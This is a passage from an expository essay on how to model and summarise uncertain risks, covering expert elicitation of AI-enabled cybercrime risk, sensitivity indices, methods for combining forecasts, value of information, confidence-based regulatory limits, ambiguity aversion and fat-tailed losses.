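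Murray and colleagues also compared the distributions after adjusting for their scale. The human experts' distributions still developed heavier tails as AI improved, while the AI panel's showed no clear pattern. The experts' response may be more sensible, since they had to imagine the effects of systems that did not yet exist. They disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and this disagreement grew for more capable AI. Their probability estimates varied less, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 1.

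Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as might be expected, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. Some of the ranges were therefore probably too narrow.

### No single source of uncertainty

To find out which factors caused the spread, Murray and colleagues used a sensitivity index developed by the statistician Emanuele Borgonovo. It measures how much the distribution of the total risk would change, on average, if someone learned the true value of one factor:

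$$\delta_i=\frac12\,E\left[\int\big|f(y)-f(y\mid X_i)\big|\,dy\right]$$

Here f(y) is the density of the total risk, and f(y | Xᵢ) is its density once factor Xᵢ is known. The integral is the area between the two curves. The index is 0 if learning the factor would not change the density, and it can't exceed 1.

Suppose the total is the product of two independent factors, each equally likely to be 1 or 10. The total is then 1, 10 or 100, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. If we learn that the first factor is 1, the total is equally likely to be 1 or 10, so a quarter of the probability has moved from 100 to 1. Learning that the factor is 10 would instead move a quarter from 1 to 100, so the index is 0.25. Unlike a share of the variance, the index is the same whether we measure the total in dollars or in logarithms of dollars.

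The four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty, so research on any one of them, such as how many people would take up AI-assisted crime, would narrow these estimates only modestly. In Sandberg and colleagues' model of the galaxy, by contrast, one factor accounted for nearly all of the variance in log N.

A separate calculation divides the increase in risk, rather than the uncertainty, among the factors. Because the factors are multiplied, each one's contribution is the logarithm of the ratio by which it grew. If AI doubled the number of attackers and raised the damage per attack by 41%, the growth in attackers would account for two-thirds of the increase and the added damage for one-third. No single factor contributed the most in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

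### Limits of the models

The AI panel is a weak point, because all nine sets of results depend on it. In the scenario that both groups estimated, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying three quantities that are each 70% too low makes the product too low by a factor of 37. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the panel's. Murray and colleagues therefore warn that the panel may systematically underestimate risk. Other evidence on such panels is mixed. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate them, cites work in which AI forecasts were nearly as accurate as those of human crowds. It also cites a study in which AI ratings of scenarios agreed only moderately with human ones.

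Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't model the covariance between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although easier crimes should attract more criminals. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely: 10 groups attack with a 1% success rate, or 50 groups attack with a 5% rate. Multiplying the averages, 30 groups and 3%, gives 0.9 successes per round of attacks, but the true mean is 1.3, or 44% higher. Drawing one expert at a time captures this link only if the experts who expect more success also expect more attackers.

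Extreme losses get little attention. The experts estimate a range for the average damage per attack, and those who picture ordinary attacks may forget the rare disasters that belong in that average. If one attack in 10,000 cost $10 billion, it would add $1 million to the average, more than doubling the baseline figure. The PERT distribution fitted for recovery costs has a 95th percentile of $1.5 million, so it gives an average that high less than a 5% chance. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a companion paper on how other industries model risk, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also warn that analysts short of time may underestimate catastrophic outcomes.

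The model's structure also leaves out better defences, which would lower the risk, and entirely new kinds of attack, which would raise it. It assumes attackers have zero chance of succeeding by a route it doesn't include. For now, Murray and colleagues recommend using the figures for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first, and advise against basing decisions on the exact values.

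### Separating frequency from severity

The 95th percentile in the ransomware table does not describe an unusually bad year. It is a high estimate of the average year, because the experts' ranges leave out year-to-year luck. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a model from insurance, the compound Poisson process, that includes this luck. Harmful events happen at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes a random loss X. The total loss S in a year then has

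$$E[S]=\lambda\,E[X],\qquad \mathrm{Var}(S)=\lambda\,E[X^2]$$

If attacks average 128 a year and each costs $0.8 million, the mean annual loss is $102 million, with a standard deviation of only $9 million. A $10 billion event that happens on average once a century has almost the same mean, $100 million a year, but a standard deviation of $1 billion. An insurer would treat these risks very differently, but a single figure for expected annual harm doesn't show the difference. For important decisions, Touzet and colleagues favour showing a family of risk curves, which keeps disagreement between experts separate from chance variation.

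### Biological risk and loss of control

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) applies similar arithmetic to biological weapons. It multiplies the success probabilities of a series of steps and weights each simulated success by the expected number of casualties. A statistical model estimates the probabilities by comparing each step with the 20 most similar examples, so experts don't estimate ranges for them. If the simulation holds those probabilities fixed, the results vary only by chance, as they did in Forgan's simulated galaxies.

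*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests applying SaferAI's method to biological risk, with a distribution for AI's effect at each stage. But experts on biological weapons would have to judge mostly hypothetical attacks, without the decades of incident reports that cybercrime experts can consult. The baseline would rest on much weaker evidence, so the experts' training and the handling of their disagreements would matter more.

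Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a more flexible structure in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They use Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each event can depend on several others, with phishing as their case study. Such a network could represent the link between success rates and the number of attackers, but it requires more estimates, since an event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions can need 1,024 separate probabilities.

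Members of the Berkeley and SaferAI groups later compared their approaches in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts. They find no consensus on the best method, although the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. They note that reactor engineers can specify most failures in advance, which is much harder for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. How to validate the models is also unresolved.

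Murray and colleagues expect their method to work for loss of control over AI too, but they have tested it in depth only on cybercrime. They would also need to change their usual comparison with a world without AI, because that world has no baseline rate of losing control over AI.

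## Which summary should guide a decision

Froolow's simulation has a mean of 9.65% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.6%. According to him, the Future Fund would treat an estimate below 7% or above 35% as a major change from its own 15%. The fund would therefore keep roughly the same plans if it used the mean, but would overturn them if it used the geometric mean of odds.

### A bet on two coins

The fund had defined the probabilities it wanted as fair betting odds, so one of Froolow's readers tested the two averages with a bet. A player tosses two coins and wins only if both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but the player has no idea which. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%. Winning pays $80 and losing costs $20.

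If p is the chance of winning, the expected gain in dollars is 80p − 20(1 − p), or 100p − 20, so the bet is worth taking if p is above 20%. The mean of the two possible chances is 25%, which gives an expected gain of $5. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a chance of about 9%, which gives an expected loss of $11. The mean gives the right answer if the two coins are equally likely, because the player loses $19 on average with the bad coin and gains $29 with the good one, for an overall average gain of $5. A casino that offered this bet to thousands of people, choosing the second coin afresh each time, would lose about $5 per customer.

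The mean gives the right answer because expected value is linear in probability. If an action costs C and brings a benefit V with an uncertain probability p, then

$$E[pV-C]=E[p]\,V-C$$

and nothing about the distribution of p matters except its mean. This doesn't require anyone to be indifferent to risk. A player who would find a $20 loss painful can replace the dollars with measures of how much each outcome matters to them, and the formula is still linear in p. It does require V and C to be the same whatever p is. If a catastrophe would also be worse in the worlds where it is likelier, the covariance between the two has to be added.

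In a footnote, Froolow first suggested that the geometric mean of odds would be the right choice for a forecaster paid according to a scoring rule, which penalizes forecasts that turn out to be far from what happened. He withdrew the suggestion when readers questioned it. Under the Brier score, a forecast of q costs (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Under the logarithmic score, it costs −ln q or −ln(1 − q). If the forecaster's uncertain probability has mean m, the expected penalties are

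$$E[\text{Brier}]=m(1-q)^2+(1-m)q^2=m(1-m)+(q-m)^2$$

$$E[\text{log}]=-m\ln q-(1-m)\ln(1-q)$$

The Brier penalty is smallest when q = m. So is the logarithmic penalty, whose slope, (q − m)/(q(1 − q)), is zero at that point. For the two coins, a forecast of 25% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.19 and an expected logarithmic penalty of 0.56. For a forecast of 9%, they are 0.21 and 0.67.

### Sevilla's case for the geometric mean of odds

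The case for using the geometric mean of odds is much stronger when the task is to combine several people's forecasts. Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, recommends it as the default for this.

One of his reasons is that taking the ordinary mean discards most of a confident expert's information. If an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider with private information gives it one in 1,000, the mean is about 5%. It hardly changes if the insider says one in 10,000 instead, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.0% to 0.33%.

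Another reason to use the geometric mean of odds is a property called external Bayesianity. When new evidence arrives and the experts agree on its strength, it shouldn't matter whether they update before or after combining their forecasts. Suppose two experts give probabilities of 10% and 50%, which are odds of 1/9 and 1, and the evidence triples the odds. Combining first gives odds of 1/3, which triple to 1. Updating first gives odds of 1/3 and 3, whose geometric mean is also 1, so the answer is 50% either way. With the ordinary mean of the probabilities, updating first gives 50% but combining first gives 56%.

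Alex Mennen, who argues for the ordinary mean in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, replied that this property is a fault, because evidence should also lead us to give more weight to the expert who expected it more. Suppose the evidence has a 30% chance of appearing if the event is going to happen and a 10% chance if it isn't. The expert who gave the event a 10% chance then expected the evidence with 12% probability, and the expert who gave it 50% expected the evidence with 20% probability. If we update each expert's estimate and then reweight the experts 12 to 20, the weighted mean is 56%, the same as when we combine first. The ordinary mean is therefore also consistent, as long as the weights change.

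Sevilla's better argument is empirical. He cites a study led by Ville Satopää in which the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median on 69 geopolitical questions answered by 1,300 forecasters. A reader of Sevilla's post then scored the methods on 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with lower scores being better.

| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
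|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, recent forecasts weighted more | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median, recent forecasts weighted more | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Mean, recent forecasts weighted more | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Geometric mean of odds, equal weights | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Mean, equal weights | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of odds performed best in both halves of the table, but giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing which average was used.

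This is consistent with the proof that the mean has the best expected score, because the proof concerns one person's uncertainty, while forecasters can each hold different evidence. Suppose two people start at even odds, and each privately finds an independent clue that multiplies the odds of the event by four. Both report 80%. Someone who knew both clues would put the odds at 16 to 1, or 94%, but any average of the two reports is 80%. A method that gives more extreme answers will therefore tend to do well with such groups, and the geometric mean of odds usually gives more extreme answers than the mean.

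Mennen suspected that this accounted for the whole advantage of the geometric mean of odds. Sevilla tested the idea by pushing both averages towards 0% or 100%, each by the amount that gave it the best score. The two then had equal Brier scores, but the geometric mean of odds still did slightly better on the logarithmic score. Sevilla chose the amounts after seeing the outcomes, so the test is only suggestive.

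The computer scientist Eric Neyman gave a theoretical reason to use the geometric mean of odds. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 50%. Under the logarithmic score, forecasting the geometric mean of their odds, 25%, beats the average score from picking an expert at random by 0.11, whether or not the event happens. No other forecast guarantees as much. The ordinary mean, 30%, gains 0.29 if the event happens but only 0.04 if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, the ordinary mean has the best guarantee. A guarantee is useful to someone who has no view about which expert is right. Someone who thinks the experts are equally likely to be right should put the event at 30%, and at that probability the ordinary mean has the higher expected gain under the logarithmic score, 0.118 against 0.112.

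### Ord's objections

Toby Ord, who co-wrote the Fermi paradox paper, objected that a method can score well for accuracy and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain, and another is worth 500 with a probability that one expert puts at 10% and another at 0.1%. The mean probability is 5.05%, so the gamble is worth about 25 and is the better choice. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 1%, which makes the gamble seem worth only about 5, less than the certain option.

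If the second expert instead says one in a billion, the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds drops so far that the gamble looks worse than the certain 10 even if the prize is a thousand times larger. If the second expert says exactly zero, no prize is large enough to justify the gamble under the geometric mean, even though an equally trusted expert still gives it a 10% chance of paying off. Ord finds this result crazy, and the geometric mean of odds is hard to defend as a rule for spending money.

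Some forecasters doubted that anyone sensible would give such an extreme probability. Ord replied that scientific experts often do. They build a model, calculate a probability such as 10⁻¹², and report it without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. An extreme figure can therefore mean that the expert knows a great deal or has overlooked something. The geometric mean of odds always weights the figure as if the expert knew a great deal.

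Ord doesn't think the mean of the probabilities is always right either. Suppose two experts put an institution's annual chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%, and a decision depends on how long it will last. The mean probability of 5.05% gives a lifespan of about 20 years. But if one of the experts is right and we can't tell which, the institution will last either 10 years or 1,000 on average, so its expected lifespan is 505 years. The two answers differ because expected lifespan is 1/p, which isn't linear in p, so the mean has to be taken over lifespans. As in the bet, the method is to work out the consequence in each possible world and then take the mean of the consequences.

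He also showed that no formula that uses only the experts' numbers can be right in every case. For example, three players, A, B and C, are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and privately report a 50% chance that C will win. A player holding the king would have reported 0%, so C must have it. The correct probability is therefore 100%, but any average of the two reports is 50%.

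Sevilla accepted much of this. He later advised using the mean for models whose assumptions exclude one another, and the geometric mean of odds for forecasts by people who have already weighed everything they know, including other people's arguments. In Ord's gamble, exactly one expert is right, so the experts represent two possible worlds and the mean applies.

By that standard, 1.6% is the wrong summary of Froolow's simulation. He treats each synthetic estimate as a world we might live in, so the right summary is the mean, 9.65%. If the aim is instead to combine opinions, the synthetic estimates are a poor basis, because most of them represent opinions that nobody in the survey held. Each respondent's direct answer about the overall risk is closest to a considered forecast, and the geometric mean of odds of those answers is 23.2%. Multiplying each person's own six answers before combining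 them gives 2.3%, so the respondents' overall judgments are much higher than their answers about the individual steps imply. Choosing an average doesn't settle which set of answers an analyst should trust.

### What it is worth to find out

Froolow's main claim is that any average leaves out the information a planner needs. He is right about one kind of decision, whether to investigate before acting.

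Suppose a disaster would cost 100. Its probability is 1% in four of five equally likely worlds and 50% in the fifth. A precaution that costs 20 would remove the risk completely. The mean probability is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%, so doing nothing has an expected cost of 10.8 and is better than paying 20. If a planner could first learn which world holds, they would do nothing in the four safe worlds, at an expected cost of 1, and buy the precaution in the fifth. The expected cost would then be

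$$0.8\times1+0.2\times20=4.8$$

Learning the true risk is therefore worth up to 6. This value can't be calculated from the mean alone, because a risk known to be exactly 10.8% has the same mean and leaves nothing to learn. The median of 1% and the geometric mean of odds of 2.5% aren't enough to calculate it either.

Even when the spread is wide, information has value only if it could change the decision, and here the decision changes at a probability of 20%. All the cases below have a mean of 10.8%.

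| Risk in four worlds | Risk in the fifth | Expected cost after finding out | Value of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8% | 10.8% | 10.8 | 0 |
| 9% | 18% | 10.8 | 0 |
| 8% | 22% | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 50% | 4.8 | 6.0 |

Research rarely gives a certain answer, and its value falls quickly as it becomes less reliable. If a test identified the type of world correctly 80% of the time, the planner would buy the precaution after an alarm and do nothing otherwise. The expected cost would be 9.0, so the test would be worth only 1.8.

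Froolow thinks that learning which kind of world we live in could be worth trillions of dollars, because a safe world wouldn't need expensive defences against AI. That could be true, but his survey can't support such a figure, because it doesn't show whether researchers could resolve the disagreement before the decision has to be made. His comparison with the trouser shop is also incomplete. The shop can look at each customer and sell them a pair that fits, but a government has only one world and, until it learns more, has to choose a single policy for all the worlds it might be in.

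The planner still uses the mean in all of these calculations, even with the full distribution available. At each decision, the planner compares expected costs by averaging over the uncertainty that remains.

### Which uncertainty an intervention can change

The spread doesn't show whether work on a problem would do any good. Effort could be worthwhile even if the risk is either close to zero or close to certain, as the earlier urn example shows with its 10% overall chance of drawing a dangerous ball.

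An intervention might improve the contents of whichever urn comes up, or it might make the safer urn more likely to come up, for example by moving one percentage point of probability to it from the more dangerous urn. In the first case, if effort has the S-shaped effect described earlier, a little of it lowers a risk p in proportion to p(1 − p).

| Possible risks (chance of each urn) | Benefit of improving the balls, compared with a known 10% risk | Fall in overall risk from shifting the urns by one point |
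|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1% (50%, 50%) | about 100% | 0.002 points |
| 1% or 19% (50%, 50%) | 91% | 0.18 points |
| 0.1% or 99.1% (90%, 10%) | 2% | 0.99 points |

The most divided case is the worst for a planner who can only improve the balls and the best for one who can influence the urns. We can't tell from a simulated distribution which kind of planner we are.

### Limits that require confidence

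Some rules require confidence that a risk is below a limit, rather than comparing the limit with the mean. SaferAI designed its method partly to support statements about confidence. Murray and colleagues give the example of 90% confidence that a model with a certain benchmark score will cause more than $1 billion of expected damage a year. They hope regulators will set numerical limits for AI, as US aviation rules do for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing, which must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

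Requiring 95% confidence that the risk is below a limit means comparing the limit with the 95th percentile of the risk distribution. If the limit is 1%, this rule can lead to the opposite decision from one based on the mean.

| Possible risks (chance of each) | Mean | 95th percentile | Rule based on the mean | Rule requiring 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (90%) or 2% (10%) | 0.29% | 2% | Pass | Fail |
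| 0.01% (96%) or 50% (4%) | 2.0% | 0.01% | Fail | Pass |

The confidence rule is usually stricter than a limit on the mean, because the mean of a lognormal distribution stays below the 95th percentile unless the error factor is above about 220. The confidence rule also gives a company a reason to collect data, since a narrower distribution makes the limit easier to meet, whereas a company judged on the mean can't expect new data to lower it. But the rule has a serious weakness, which is that it ignores how high the risk is in the worst 5% of cases. As the second row of the table shows, a company can pass despite a 4% chance that its risk of disaster is 50%. Froolow's statement that the risk is probably below 3% is weaker still, since it ignores the size of the risk in half the cases.

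A legal requirement for "confidence" can also cover only the error from running a limited number of simulations. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires the Department of Energy to run many simulations of an underground store for nuclear waste in New Mexico. Each simulation produces a curve showing the chance that radioactive releases will exceed any given amount. The department must show with at least 95% statistical confidence that the mean of these curves meets the containment requirements, which is possible even if fewer than 95% of the curves meet them. If the true mean complies, running enough simulations will eventually show this with the required confidence.

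The same regulations also require enough simulations that, at two specified release levels, the highest curve has at least a 95% chance of exceeding the 99th percentile of all possible curves. If the simulations are independent, the chance that all n curves fall below that percentile is 0.99ⁿ, so 299 are enough. The department must also display the full range of curves, although compliance depends on the mean, as it does for reactors.

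### Aversion to unknown probabilities

Many people would refuse the two-coin bet even after following the arithmetic, because they dislike not knowing the odds. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described this reaction in 1961. In his example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

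No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies red is more likely. Yellow wins in both of the other bets, so preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies black is more likely. In each case, people choose the bet whose chance they know, 30 in 90 or 60 in 90. Ellsberg thought reasonable people could stand by these choices after reflection.

In one formal version of this attitude, from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, a person judges each option by its worst expected value across all the probabilities they take seriously. For the two-coin bet, the worst case is a loss of $19, so this person refuses. They would also refuse the other side, where the worst case is a loss of $29. In the precaution example, the worst case is a 50% chance of losing 100, so they would pay 20 to avoid it, although doing nothing costs only 10.8 on average. If they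 knew the risk was 10.8%, they would not pay, so for them uncertainty about a risk is itself a reason for more precaution.

Critics object that this attitude leads people to undo their own plans. Suppose someone has chosen "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", and then hears that the ball isn't yellow. The choice is now between black and red, and they prefer red, so they switch to the bet they had rejected. If the ball had been yellow, either bet would have won. Because they can foresee the switch, they might even pay not to learn whether the ball is yellow. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who raised such objections in 2009, suggest that people are misapplying a sensible habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet with unknown odds often knows more than the person who accepts it.

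That explanation is plausible for a bet on a stranger's urn, since the stranger may be trying to win money, but less plausible for a natural hazard. Judging options by their worst cases also gives little guidance when all of those cases are terrible. Banning AI research, for instance, might leave people with outdated methods of oversight if the ban later failed. A government that looked only at worst cases would have to compare that outcome with the worst result of having no ban, without considering how likely either was.

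### When the expected loss has no limit

An uncertain probability always has a finite mean because it can't exceed 1, but a loss with no upper limit can have an infinite mean. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is 1/x, for any x above 1. The median loss is only 2. But losses between 1 and 10 contribute 2.3 to the mean, and each further factor of ten adds another 2.3, so the mean is infinite. In a Monte Carlo simulation of this loss, the average tends to rise as the number of runs grows, with a jump whenever a very large value is drawn.

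In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that parameter uncertainty can make the expected loss from climate change infinite. Suppose eventual warming follows a normal distribution, but scientists have to estimate its standard deviation from limited data and can't put an upper limit on it. Averaging over the possible standard deviations gives a distribution with a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme warming falls only as a power of its size. If the harm grows exponentially with warming, it grows faster than the probability shrinks, and the expected loss is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the expected loss remains infinite after any finite number of them.

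No real loss is infinite, so Weitzman considered capping losses at the value of everything humanity could lose. The mean loss then depends on the cap, sometimes very strongly. If the chance of a loss exceeding x is 1/x, raising the cap from a million to a trillion only about doubles the mean, from 15 to 29. If the chance is 1/√x, the same change raises the mean from about 2,000 to about two million. Choosing between the two tails would require evidence about disasters that have never happened.

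William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that Weitzman's result depends on treating a collapse in consumption as infinitely bad. Anyone who believed that would give up almost everything to remove the tiniest chance of it, and societies don't treat asteroids that way. Robert Pindyck added that once the harm has a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. Limiting the harm makes the mean finite, but doesn't make it easy to estimate. The PERT distributions that Murray and colleagues use for damage always have a mean because they have a fixed maximum, but the mean depends on that maximum, which is inferred from the experts' ranges.
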